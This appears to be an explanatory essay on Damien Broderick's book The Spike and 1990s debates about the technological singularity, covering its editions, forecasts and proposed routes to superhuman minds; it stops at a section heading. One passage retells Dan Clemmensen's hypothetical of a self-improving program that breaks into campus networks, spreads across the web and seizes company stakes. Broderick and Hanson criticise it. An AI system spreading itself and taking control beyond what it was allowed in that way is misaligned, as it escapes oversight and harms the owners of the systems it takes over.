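# Damien Broderick's The Spike and early thinking about the technological singularity

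## Damien Broderick and the making of The Spike

*The Spike* is a popular science book by the Australian writer Damien Broderick (1944–2025), published in Melbourne in 1997 and, in a revised edition, in New York in 2001. It is about the technological singularity, a term that Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction novelist, used for the point at which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. Broderick called that point the Spike because a graph of technical progress over time stays low for most of history and then climbs until it is almost vertical. Few earlier books had dealt with the idea, and much of this one grew out of an argument on an email list among the small group of people who then took it most seriously.

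### Fiction, criticism and science writing

Broderick came from Melbourne and published his first story in 1964, at twenty. His first novel, *Sorcerer's World* (1970), received little attention. The critic Rich Horton, in Black Gate's obituary *Damien Broderick, April 22, 1944* (2025), thought the neglect was perhaps deserved, and Broderick himself later rewrote the book as *The Black Grail*. He reworked much of his fiction, so readers need to check which version they have. *The Dreaming Dragons* (1980) brought him wider notice and a Ditmar, one of the two main Australian science fiction awards, along with the Aurealis. Horton counts four Ditmars and three Aurealis Awards over his career.

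He was also a scholar whose doctoral dissertation, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Broderick, Damien*, dealt with the semiotics (the study of how signs carry meaning) of fiction, science and science fiction, with special attention to the American novelist Samuel R. Delany. In it he also attacked parts of literary deconstruction and defended a realism that answers to "the insistence of the empirical". In *Reading by Starlight* (1995) he brought the term "megatext" into science fiction criticism for the shared devices, terms and references that mark almost every story in the genre, whether or not the author knows it. When a member of the email list called him a professor, Broderick (1997) replied in *The Spike, minting, uploads and me* that he was only a research associate at Melbourne University, which paid for his email and photocopying and got "useful publication points" in return.

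Broderick followed *The Spike* with *The Last Mortal Generation* (1999), on the prospect of much longer lives, and *Year Million* (2008), a collection of original essays on the far future that he edited. In *Consciousness and Science Fiction* (2018), he returned to the genre to examine how it treats minds.

Throughout this period, Broderick was also interested in parapsychology, the study of claimed powers such as telepathy. Richard Silberstein, a fellow student at Monash University in the mid-1960s, recalled in a comment under Horton's obituary that they discussed the subject there. He also recalled that Broderick came back to him in 1990 for statistical advice on what became *The Lotto Effect* (1992). In *Outside the Gates of Science* (2007), Broderick argued for bringing the paranormal into mainstream research. He and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel then edited *Evidence for Psi* (2015),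 a collection of thirteen research reports.

In the 2001 edition of *The Spike*, in a passage that Ray Kurzweil's website carried as part of *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001), Broderick proposed a "bogosity" scale on which creation science scores ten and quantum theory scores zero. Many scientists, he wrote, would put parapsychology in the high eights and nines, and the near-term prospects of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) only a little lower. Broderick gave both a five, and he gave the rising curve towards the singularity a five as well. Readers who think parapsychology deserves a much higher score may reasonably question the other two scores, although his argument about computers doesn't depend on psychic powers.

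### The Judas Mandala and "virtual reality"

Some twenty years before *The Spike*, Broderick wrote *The Judas Mandala*, a novel about people living under minds far stronger than their own. In his post *shameless plug*, Broderick (2002) says he wrote it in the mid-1970s. It was published in 1982. Maggie Roche, an unemployed poet and single mother in 2009, is thrown four thousand years forward into a world that belongs to the Ull Lords. The e-book blurb that Broderick copied into his post expands the name to "Upload Lifeform Lords" and describes them as hybrids of human and machine. (Uploading means scanning a brain in enough detail to run its mind on a computer.) Hachette's synopsis describes them as cyborgs who were built to live forever and want to rule the universe, and the ordinary humans around them as their "virtual reality devotees". Roche turns out to be the first time traveller in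 history, and the future of the cosmos depends on what she does.

Both summaries describe revised texts. Hachette's places the opening after the "Great Recession", a phrase that came into common use only after the crash of 2008. Some of the vocabulary that makes the novel look prophetic, especially "upload", may therefore have been added after 1982.

The same caution applies to the novel's main claim to fame, that it coined the term "virtual reality". The 2002 blurb, which calls the novel a classic, makes this claim, as does the author note on Hachette's *Damien Broderick* page. Horton thought it seemed to be true.

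The phrase "virtual reality" is much older. The French playwright Antonin Artaud described the theatre as "la réalité virtuelle" in *Le théâtre et son double* (1938), which the website History of Information lists as perhaps the first use. Marshall (2012) explains in *Just wondering where all of this can fit into Artaud* that Artaud was comparing theatre with alchemy, and that he thought both deal in mirages. In English, the earliest example in the *Oxford English Dictionary* dates from 1979, according to Shapiro (2024) in *Possible Antedating of "Virtual Reality"*. Shapiro adds a possible earlier example from February 1976, a *Boston Globe* notice headed "Virtual Realities" for a Harvard exhibition that included computer-generated films.

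Jaron Lanier, the computer entrepreneur whose company sold the first data gloves, usually gets the credit for the modern technical term, from about 1981. In *Get a life, virtually speaking*, Durham doubts that too and points to a spoof IBM bulletin that promised an operating system called "Virtual Reality". The bulletin is dated February 1983. If that is right, it came after Broderick's novel and does not affect his claim.

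The SF Encyclopedia's *Virtual Reality* entry supports a narrower claim. It lists *The Judas Mandala*, a book "with many and confusing virtual realities", as the first use of the phrase in science fiction that its editors can trace, though an earlier story could still be found. The mid-1970s manuscript would not support the broader claim even if it contained the phrase, since Artaud's use was in print nearly forty years before.

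### Vinge's claim and the Extropians list

The best-known statement of the idea that *The Spike* set out to explain is *The Singularity*, a paper Vinge (1993) wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it might happen: computers might "wake up"; large networks might do so together with their users; people might become so closely linked to their machines that the combination counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge argued that once minds better than ours do the inventing, progress will speed up, and they will invent still better minds, each generation sooner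 than the last, so that our models of the future will no longer work.

Vinge acknowledged earlier versions of the idea. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, though Vinge thought he meant ordinary technical progress, and the statistician I. J. Good had described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Vinge considered superhuman minds the essential part. He also allowed that the singularity might never happen, for instance if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed.

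Broderick found people who wanted to argue about this on the mailing list of the Extropians, a 1990s movement of transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Dan Clemmensen (1997) recalled in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario* that a group on the list began discussing the singularity and similar events that might occur within fifty years in 1996. Some expected an abrupt break, probably starting with a few people, which would appear as a "spike" in the rate of change. Others expected a slower "swell" involving many more people from the start. Broderick, in Clemmensen's words, "converted this discussion into the core of the book", made it more coherent, and added a good deal on two older authors, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler.

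Clemmensen was hardly a neutral witness. The book quotes him often, and he called himself the most radical of the group, having predicted in May 1996 that a singularity would come within ten years. But other evidence supports him. John K. Clark, another member, appears in the book as "Pelagius", arguing about uploading with an opponent called "Augustine". The book also devotes about six pages to Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Review of "The Spike"*, also alerted the list to a footnote on page 261 that makes blunt remarks about its members but is not indexed under their names.

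### The two editions

Broderick wrote the original text in 1996, and Reed published it in Melbourne in August 1997 as *The Spike: Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future*. That October, Broderick told the list that Cornell University Press had shown interest but withdrawn because the book was not academic enough. Simon & Schuster declined because it had something similar on the way. Broderick (1999) did not announce a New York buyer until December 1999, in *THE SPIKE in the USA by end of 2000*. He expected a "slightly revised/updated edition" and asked list members for corrections. The new text was on its way to the publisher by early February 2000, according to a message from Broderick that Ivey (2000) quotes in *Re: Singularity in the newspapers*. Tor published it in early 2001 under its Forge imprint, with the subtitle *How Our Lives Are Being Transformed by Rapidly Advancing Technologies*.

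The changes were larger than "slightly" suggested. When Clark asked about big changes, Broderick (2001) said in *Re: The Spike* that he had made the opening easier for general readers and replaced as many of the technological examples as he could. The largest change was a long closing chapter that summarised what various thinkers, ending with Yudkowsky, believed about how and when a singularity would occur.

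The excerpts on Kurzweil's site confirm that Broderick updated the book. To show how fast computing power was growing, he used the largest known prime numbers, which take enormous calculation to find. He cites the September 1996 record, which had 378,632 digits, then a prime of 909,525 digits from January 1998 and one of more than two million digits from June 1999. The last two could not have appeared in a book from 1997. Most of the excerpted material contains no such evidence of updating. It also covers a lecture that Vinge gave in February 1995, a United States Air Force study of June 1996 and Clemmensen's forecast of May 1996, all of which were available to Broderick when he wrote the first version.

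Yudkowsky's review, dated 12 August 1997, shows some of what the first edition already contained. He singles out the "Alpha Point", the "Utility Fog" (a proposed swarm of microscopic robots that could link up to imitate any object) and Moravec's "Exes", beings descended from humans but no longer human. He also praises a distinction between "Transcension, Inflexion Point, and Event Horizon", three ways of thinking about what the singularity is. The computer scientist Susan Stepney (2001) also reviewed the Reed edition, in *Books : reviews*. She notes that it covers nanotechnology, uploading and frozen heads awaiting revival, along with arguments against the whole vision and proposals for how to prepare. She also mentions a speculation about life just after the Big Bang, which is probably the Alpha Point.

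Much of this went into the American edition. Publishers Weekly's review, *THE SPIKE*, describes uploading, the freezing of the terminally ill and "Santa Claus machines" that could build almost anything. The reviewer warned that the vocabulary might still be too specialised for the average reader, so the new opening had perhaps not achieved all that Broderick hoped. A German translation followed in 2003. AustLit's record for *The Spike* gives its title as *Die molekulare Manufaktur*, with a subtitle about nanotechnology. This title presented the book as a guide to molecular manufacturing and left out the singularity.

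### Reception in Australia

Nearly everything known about how *The Spike* was first received comes from Broderick himself. *Re: The Spike* (Broderick, 1997) describes him talking himself hoarse in radio interviews that August. Most interviewers were fascinated, with "the mandatory shivers of terror". One in Perth listened to him explain that nanotechnology would destroy and remake the whole economy within fifty years, and then asked what people would be wearing in 2050. Broderick thought thousands of readers would start from the same question, and for their sake he had written parts of the book in a tone of mock shock that irritated the Extropians.

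The press was cooler, and by November Broderick (1997) reported in *THE SPIKE reviewed* that there had been "surprisingly few" newspaper and magazine reviews. He called two of them "venomous and patronising", including one by a former chairman of the Commission for the Future, a semi-public think-tank, and had published sarcastic replies. A kinder review by a former politician had just appeared in the Melbourne *Age*. Hachette's author note calls *The Spike* an Australian popular-science best seller and says Arthur C. Clarke recommended it, but the note is publicity copy and gives no sales figures.

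### Whether it was the first

Whether *The Spike* was the first book-length treatment of the singularity depends on how narrowly one defines the subject. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler had described a future transformed by molecular machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had argued that intelligent machines would overtake their makers and that human minds might move into computers. Vinge drew on both authors in 1993, and Broderick drew on them too. Clark (1997), in *The Spike*, recommended Broderick's book as the best popular account of nanotechnology since Drexler's and the best on its implications since Moravec's.

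Those earlier books, though, are about particular technologies and what they would lead to. Neither is about Vinge's central claim, that superhuman intelligence sets a limit on what anyone today can foresee. *The Spike* was an early book on that subject. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry names two book-length non-fiction treatments, *The Spike* and Ray Hammond's *The World in 2030* (2007), and lists Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as further reading. *The Spike* is the earliest of the three by eight years.

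## Why Broderick expected runaway change, and when

In the 2001 edition of *The Spike*, Broderick accepted that each technology follows an S-curve: it improves slowly at first, speeds up, and levels off as it reaches its limits. He still expected runaway change, because new technologies keep replacing those that have levelled off, and because machines would one day take over inventing new ones.

### From S-curves to a Spike

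The first part of the argument came from a lecture Vinge gave in San Diego in 1995. A large technology such as computing consists of many smaller ones, and when one levels off, another continues the growth. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits then replaced separate transistors. A line drawn along the tops of these S-curves can keep doubling at regular intervals even though each curve flattens. Vinge expected computing to continue this doubling for another thirty years.

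Until now, people have designed each new machine, working at human speed. Vinge expected superhuman minds to remove that limit, and asked his audience what a machine in charge of its own development would build five months later, and five months after that. Clemmensen, whom Broderick quotes at length, wrote that growth would change from exponential to "hyper-exponential". The line on Broderick's graph becomes almost vertical.

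Vinge's idea did not depend on the graph of progress becoming vertical. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the idea from about a dozen people, including Broderick. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that it combined three separate claims: that progress would become extremely fast, that superhuman minds would exist, and that nobody could foresee what they would do. Vinge replied that the speed was only a plausible side effect of superhuman minds, and that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. Broderick agreed that the effect on human life mattered as well as the shape of the graph. But he named the event "the Spike" after that shape, and most of the evidence he tested was about it.

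A simple example, which is not Broderick's, shows how exponential growth differs from faster growth. Suppose computing power doubles every two years. It grows about a thousandfold in twenty years and a millionfold in forty, but it never becomes infinite. Now suppose the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, all the doublings finish within four years, however many there are. The tenth ends about a day and a half before the four years are up. Yudkowsky had used the same series in *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay that *The Spike* quotes.

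The curve becomes vertical only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, and shrinks fast enough for all the doublings to fit into a finite period. If they took 2 years, then 1, then ⅔, then ½ (two years divided by one, two, three, four and so on), the total time would grow without limit, and there would be no date by which all of them had happened. Past S-curves can't show whether the doubling time would shrink fast enough, because people designed every technology on them.

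Hanson doubted that it would. If an engineer could always make itself one per cent smarter with the same amount of work, he wrote, its intelligence would explode within a finite time. But people usually make the easiest improvements first, which leaves the harder ones. Computers had made chip designers more productive for decades, but the designers' task had also become harder, so the gains had not sped up Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years.

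Alexander Chislenko, another contributor, distrusted how forecasters chose which trend to extrapolate. They had started with population, then moved on to energy use, expansion into space, and computers as each earlier trend slowed or lost its appeal. He recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge accepted the general point but thought computing was a special case because of its plausible link to superhuman intelligence.

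### What the record primes measured

Broderick had his own doubts about the curve. He noted that an exponential is simply the next curve to try after a straight line, and that the points on a graph of computer power are not independent, since firms pay for research to make the next chip better than the last. Even so, he took the growth of the largest known prime, from 79 digits in 1951 to more than two million digits by June 1999, as evidence that progress was speeding up.

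Broderick said that the latest jump in the record prime was equivalent to doubling the previous record number every eleven seconds for sixteen months. The arithmetic is right, but the size of a prime is a poor guide to the work of finding it. The time needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of digits, according to the Prime Pages' *How Fast are the Primes Growing?* The record of June 1999 had 2.3 times as many digits as that of January 1998, so finding it took roughly twelve times as much work.

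He also used a method devised by Greg Jones, an aerospace engineer, to estimate a nearly 80 per cent chance that someone would find a prime of three million digits by November 2001. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS, 2001) announced in *GIMPS Discovers 39th Mersenne Prime* that Michael Cameron had found one with 4,053,946 digits on 14 November 2001. The forecast was correct, but one success is weak evidence for the method.

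It is also weak evidence about Moore's law. The record of September 1996 came from a Cray supercomputer, but GIMPS, which pools the spare time of volunteers' computers, has found every record since. According to The Prime Pages' *GIMPS Finds a Prime!*, the project had just over 700 participants in November 1996. *GIMPS Discovers 38th Mersenne Prime* (GIMPS, 1999) reported that by June 1999 it was using more than 21,500 computers, which together did 720 billion calculations a second. The 2001 announcement reported more than 205,000 computers and two trillion calculations a second. Richard Crandall, a mathematician at Reed College, had also found much faster ways to multiply very large numbers.

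Between September 1996 and November 2001, the number of digits in the record prime grew almost elevenfold, which by the cube rule means roughly 1,200 times as much work. Computing power that doubled every eighteen months would have grown only about elevenfold over the same period. The remaining factor of roughly a hundred came mostly from better software and pooled computers, with some luck, since nobody knows where the next prime will be.

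Growth then slowed. Caldwell's table in *The Largest Known Prime by Year* shows that the number of digits in the largest known prime did not grow tenfold again until October 2024, when it reached 41,024,320. Caldwell's last prediction was far off, and he has stopped making them. But The Prime Pages estimated that the computing power spent on the search had doubled about every sixteen months over some sixty years, close to the popular version of Moore's law.

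The primes therefore support Broderick's account of successive S-curves better than his claim of lasting acceleration. Pooled home computers took over from supercomputers and produced a burst of growth, which he expected to continue, but it then levelled off.

Broderick did not claim to be certain about the wider curve towards superhuman minds, so he provisionally gave it a middling five for "bogosity", his intuitive measure of how much wishful thinking, nonsense and outright trickery an analysis contains. The score is not a probability, so it doesn't mean that he gave the Spike even odds. He was just as critical of overly cautious forecasters. The US Air Force's 1996 study of the world in 2025 involved more than two hundred people and ran to 3,300 pages, yet none of its six scenarios included what he considered a truly discontinuous technology.

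### Cheap computing and the rest of the economy

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in a 2005 blog post, *The singularity and the knife-edge*, that even if computing keeps improving exponentially, the rest of the economy may not. He was responding to Kurzweil, not Broderick. In his view, the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, or how much more of it people buy when the price falls. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, they spend half as much again on computing, and its share of the economy rises. If they buy only one and a half times as much, spending falls by a quarter, and computing becomes a smaller part of the economy even as it improves.

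In the first case, more and more of the economy would eventually grow at the pace of Moore's law. Quiggin took this possibility seriously because technical progress in digital communications had jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent around 1990. He thought a few years of such growth across the economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant. He was more sceptical that October in *Singularity draft review* (2005), his review of Kurzweil's book. He argued that progress outside computing had become very slow, and gave the example of the book itself, which had taken six weeks to reach him from America by post, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time.

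Quiggin (2026) reposted the review in November as *The singularity and the knife-edge*, adding that for decades the elasticity had been so close to one that computing's share of the economy had stayed roughly constant. He thought it slightly more plausible that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. But he wrote that if superintelligent agents emerged, AI would grow fast enough to take over the economy. His objection therefore weakens any argument from cheap computing alone, but not Broderick's claim about what would follow if superhuman minds arrived.

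### Whether anyone can see past it

In his 1998 comment, Broderick set out three meanings of "singularity" that Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, had distinguished. In the Transcension, people become something more than human, and unknowable to us, by improving or uploading their minds. The inflexion point is where progress, following one very large S-curve, is at its fastest and starts to slow. The prediction horizon is the date beyond which people today can no longer usefully forecast, and it could arrive without anyone becoming superhuman, because the world had grown too complicated.

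Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of the three, because people used it to end discussion, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God. Yudkowsky openly advocated the Transcension. Broderick took Vinge to mean the prediction horizon, and Vinge agreed that this was part of what he had meant.

This helps to explain the sharpest criticism in the review that Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list in 1997. He complained that Broderick was still trying to describe life after the singularity in human terms, which he called a huge waste of time. He argued that people could not work out what it would be like and did not need to, because their future selves could deal with it. He thought their job was to find out how to get there. He admitted that this amounted to disagreeing with the book's whole premise.

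Yudkowsky also had smaller complaints. Broderick had been horrified by his suggestion of tinkering with children's brains, and had quoted his dramatic conclusions without the technical reasoning behind them. Yudkowsky thought Broderick had borrowed his tone of mock shock from the science writer Ed Regis. He also found the book biased towards Broderick's politics, which he placed somewhere between socialism and capitalism.

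Broderick's 1998 comment seems to answer the main charge, although it does not mention Yudkowsky. He wrote that the singularity called for "hard thinking and public dialogue", not reverence, and that people who put off thinking about it because it seemed too frightening or silly would lose their chance to influence it.

Bostrom gave a logical reason for the same view. He argued that if the future were unpredictable in Vinge's sense, we could know nothing about it. Anyone who believed that would have no reason to steer towards a good singularity, since they could not expect any action to lead to one outcome rather than another. He thought some predictions were fairly safe, such as that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

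Vinge compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson attacked this comparison, arguing that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of abstract thought, while people have general language and a science of mind and can understand much about minds more capable than their own. He expected foresight to fade gradually, with no sharp horizon. Hal Finney, a member of the Extropians list, added that even a butterfly predicts people well enough for its own purposes when it avoids large animals.

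Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more moderate view increasingly plausible. He reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued progress, and the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any in the past. He thought that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death. Hanson was disappointed that so little remained to argue about, but Vinge's concession allowed for the kind of speculation Broderick had defended.

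### The dates

The forecasts that Broderick drew on refer to different events, so they disagree less than the dates alone suggest.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Clemmensen | A self-improving superintelligence based on the internet | Before 1 May 2006 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | A seed AI (a program able to improve its own design) that surpasses human minds | About 2020 |
| Vernor Vinge | The singularity | Perhaps 2025 or 2030 |
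| Ray Kurzweil, in 1999 | Machines that can pass as human in conversation | 2029 |
| Hans Moravec | Robots with human-level intelligence | About 2040 |
| Damien Broderick | The Spike | "by 2030 (or 2050 at latest)" |

In his 1998 comment, Broderick gave a wider range, from as early as 2020 to around 2050. Much of the spread between such forecasts comes from uncertainty about how much computing power would match the human brain. Broderick reported that some optimists thought hardware a thousand times better than that of the mid-1990s would be enough, while people who believed that individual brain cells do much of the computing put the figure at a million. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the thousandfold difference between these estimates delays the date by only fifteen years.

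Clemmensen argued that nobody should believe a forecast made ten years ahead, including his own. He wrote that because technology advances exponentially or faster, most of the change needed for a singularity would come in the last year before it. Broderick called Clemmensen's date preposterous but found the reasoning persuasive.

The reasoning holds only if growth is fast enough. A quantity that doubles every eighteen months gains about 37 per cent of its final level in the last year, and one that doubles every two years gains about 29 per cent. On ordinary Moore's-law growth, people would therefore see well over half of the change before the final year. Most of it arrives in the last year only if the doubling time is less than a year. Clemmensen's claim fits the example in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, but relying on that example means assuming the runaway growth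 he was trying to predict.

Kurzweil was more confident than Broderick about both method and date. Both relied on one technology replacing another in a succession of S-curves, but Broderick gave the result a five for bogosity, while Kurzweil called it a "law of accelerating returns". *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which set out this law, appeared between the two editions of *The Spike*. It predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power by about 2020, and that people and machines would largely have merged by 2099. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) kept the method and made the singularity its main subject. According to Fourmilab's summary of that book, computing grows faster than exponentially because the exponent is itself growing, cheap hardware matches the brain around 2020, and machines become indistinguishable from people in conversation around 2030.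 Kurzweil put the singularity itself in 2045, within Broderick's range.

By late 2026 some forecasters expected the decisive steps sooner than Broderick had. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 10 November), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They calculate that AI's own help accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Broderick could only assume that machines would speed up their own improvement, and the 1.7-fold figure is an attempt to measure this effect.

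Other forecasts are later. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, the earlier of Broderick's two dates, according to *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In that debate, Erdil gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that within three years AI would improve itself through better software alone, making perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50 per cent. They disagree about whether better AI can keep finding large improvements without more computing power. Hanson raised a similar doubt in 1998.

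## The routes to superhuman minds

In *Tearing Toward the Spike*, a 2000 talk shortened from the last chapter of the revised book and published online in 2001, Broderick listed seven ways technology might produce minds far beyond ours. The routes are self-improving AI, augmented human brains, uploading, a networked intelligence on the internet, molecular assemblers, biotechnology, and a deliberate project to write a seed AI. He expected them to mix, with progress on one usually speeding up the others.

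### Faster computers and augmented brains

Broderick called self-improving AI the classic model. In this model, computers become more powerful until one matches a human mind, and that machine then designs better versions of itself. He doubted that the computers of his day would lead directly to a complete artificial mind, so he thought the date depended mostly on how fast hardware improved. One of the earliest forecasts he cited came from Peter Cochrane's team at British Telecom, which expected human-level machines as early as 2016.

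The physicist Roger Penrose argued that consciousness, and so real intelligence, depends on undiscovered physics in living neurons that ordinary computers cannot reproduce. Broderick gives Vinge's answer that Penrose did not claim this physics was supernatural, so engineers could learn to use it too. If Penrose was right, AI might take some decades longer.

The second route connects human brains to computers. Broderick's example was Kevin Warwick, a professor at Reading University who in 1998 had a chip in his arm that sensors could track. Later implants might read signals from the brain and eventually write to it, and by about 2020 people might share their thoughts directly with computers. The main obstacle was that doctors are not allowed to experiment on healthy brains out of curiosity. Broderick thought researchers who could read and write the brain's signals would soon copy its methods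 in machines, which leads back to self-improving AI.

In a 1999 interview, which the broadcaster Ramona Koval reprints in *Vale Damien Broderick, Australian SF writer, thinker and futurist*, Broderick said he was forgetting things and "becoming stupider". He hoped that implanted chips might one day make up for it.

### Uploading

If connecting brains to machines proved easier than building minds from nothing, Broderick expected uploading to follow. The uploaded copy would have the original's memories, but it would need senses and limbs, which could belong to a robot or to a body in a simulated world.

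Much of this came from Moravec. In *Mind Children*, he imagined a robot surgeon operating on a conscious patient. The surgeon measures a thin layer of the brain, writes a program that behaves the same way, and lets the patient switch between the tissue and the program with a button. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. At the end, the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. Moravec concluded that a person is a pattern and survives wherever the pattern continues.

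Broderick doubted that an uploaded copy would be the same person as the original. The problem is clearest if the scan leaves the original unharmed, because two people then remember the same childhood, and the biological one will still grow old and die. Destroying the original during the scan would leave only the copy, but it is hard to see how that could make the copy the same person.

Susan Stepney, reviewing the first edition, thought such arguments would fade once uploading became routine. She agreed with Broderick that some stories by the Australian writer Greg Egan gave strong pause for thought. In one of them, "Learning to Be Me", an implant learns to imitate its owner's brain and finally replaces it. But her six-month-old self could not have understood the person she was now, and she was happy to become someone her present self could not understand, provided that she somehow continued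 to be herself.

This argument answers the worry about change better than the worry about copying. Moravec's surgeon preserves continuity at every step, whereas a single scan produces a second person. Once uploading was common, people might also stop asking whether an upload is the same person, even if no one had answered the question.

Hanson argued that if uploads are cheap to copy, people will make so many copies that the typical one earns little more than it needs to survive. Suppose an upload costs $10,000 a year to run and can earn $50,000. Whoever pays for another copy can make up to $40,000 a year, so people keep making copies until competition for work pushes the wage down to about $10,000. Human populations take decades to grow in response to high wages, but uploads could multiply as fast as people could buy computers. Hanson did not expect everyone to be poor, because people who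 invested early and limited their copying could leave a few very rich descendants. His conclusion requires only that some people be willing to copy themselves many times and that nobody stop them.

Broderick thought uploads would lead to a Spike because they could rewrite their own code and link their minds to each other and to any AIs. He guessed this would happen in 2040 or 2050, since scanning a brain synapse by synapse might require both advanced AI and medical nanotechnology.

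Neuroscience is still far from this. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found complete wiring maps only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies. The largest comparable map of human tissue covers about one cubic millimetre, or roughly a millionth of the brain. Nobody has recorded every signal from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain, and a wiring map alone does not determine how the neurons behave.

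Zanichelli and colleagues also separate emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from simulation, which only matches its outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood event not in the diary, it would probably produce a made-up answer, while an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe the latest large brain map in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. It covers a male fly's brain and central nervous system and contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Within days, programmers had posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the virtual flies are not uploaded flies. The maker of the best-known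 video said that the system was overtrained on a single music track and made little use of visual input.

### A mind on the internet

Vinge believed that people and computers were merging through the internet faster than any other route was advancing. Clemmensen, who had the most extreme version of this idea, compared the network to water cooled below its freezing point, which can freeze all at once when a single crystal drops in. The crystal would be a piece of software, such as a program that helps people make decisions.

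In the scenario that Broderick quotes, a graduate student, probably at MIT, is programming at two in the morning when he should be studying for an English exam. He connects a decision-support program to a graphics display system and to a database of software development knowledge that he built for a class. As a first test, he asks the program to improve itself, and it does. He uses the new version to improve his operating system and then his hacking tools. With those tools he takes over the workstations in his dormitory and spreads the program across them. By about four he is breaking into the campus network, and by six he is running the program on the whole web. By the end of the trading day he owns controlling interests in companies on the New York Stock Exchange.

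As Broderick remarked, this sounds more like an ordinary person with a powerful tool than a superintelligent machine. Clemmensen counted the student and the software as one mind. For this purpose he defined intelligence very narrowly, as the ability to design and build better hardware and software, so each improvement made the pair more intelligent.

Hanson called the idea "wishful thinking" and pointed out that computers had been joining the internet for years with no conspicuous takeoff. That is good evidence against a gradual effect but weaker evidence against a sudden one, since water shows little sign of freezing until the crystal arrives. Clemmensen also doesn't explain where the better ideas come from, since a faster decision-support program may only reach the same decisions sooner.

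Other critics told Broderick that firewalls would stop the student at the first well-protected network. In the book, he answered that the right mix of people, software and connections might still come together one day, "perhaps tomorrow". In the talk, he called this the garage-band model of the singularity and very much doubted that it would happen that way. He thought it barely possible that the internet might simply wake up, but gave no date for this.

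### Molecular assemblers and who would own them

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed the assembler, a machine small enough to handle individual molecules. It would build objects atom by atom under a computer's control, holding reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where the design required. Ribosomes in living cells do something similar when they assemble proteins from genetic instructions. Assemblers could also build more assemblers, doubling in number until there were enough to make large objects cheaply. Broderick called a household version a "mint" or "anything box".

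Broderick expected nanotechnology to begin with microscopic mechanical devices and new forms of carbon, then move to factories. Drexler had predicted in 1995 that nanotechnology would arrive within twenty years. Ralph Merkle, another nanotechnology researcher, expected the computer industry to need atomic precision by 2020 to keep shrinking its circuits. Assemblers would not think, but they could supply enormous computing power and perhaps the tools for scanning brains. Broderick saw that research might stall at useful microscopic machines that could never build whatever their owners wanted. He also quoted Drexler's 1988 warning that nanotechnology would be "fertile ground for the generation of new bogosities".

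Broderick asked who would own assemblers if they worked. The first would be extremely expensive to develop, but each later one would cost little more than its raw materials and energy, so assemblers would stay scarce only if a company or government restricted them. He considered that governments might suppress them by banning their use and imprisoning or even killing their inventors. If a few owners kept the machines to themselves, everyone else would have to compete with nearly free manufacturing, but if the machines spread, people could make many of the things they now work to buy.

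Anders Sandberg, writing in Hanson's 1998 collection, thought a monopoly unlikely. An owner would have to be far enough ahead to detect and prevent every rival project, and willing to use that lead even against desperate opponents. The United States had not managed this with nuclear weapons. Nanotechnology would also come out of years of research by competing groups, and a small group would lack the range of specialists needed to stay ahead in everything. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was between a small nation and the whole world economy in size. A self-improving AI might weaken this argument, since it could supply the missing expertise.

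As of late 2026, nobody is known to have built such an assembler. In a 2013 essay, Broderick wrote that molecular manufacturing was "still on the computer monitor".

### Biotechnology and the end of ageing

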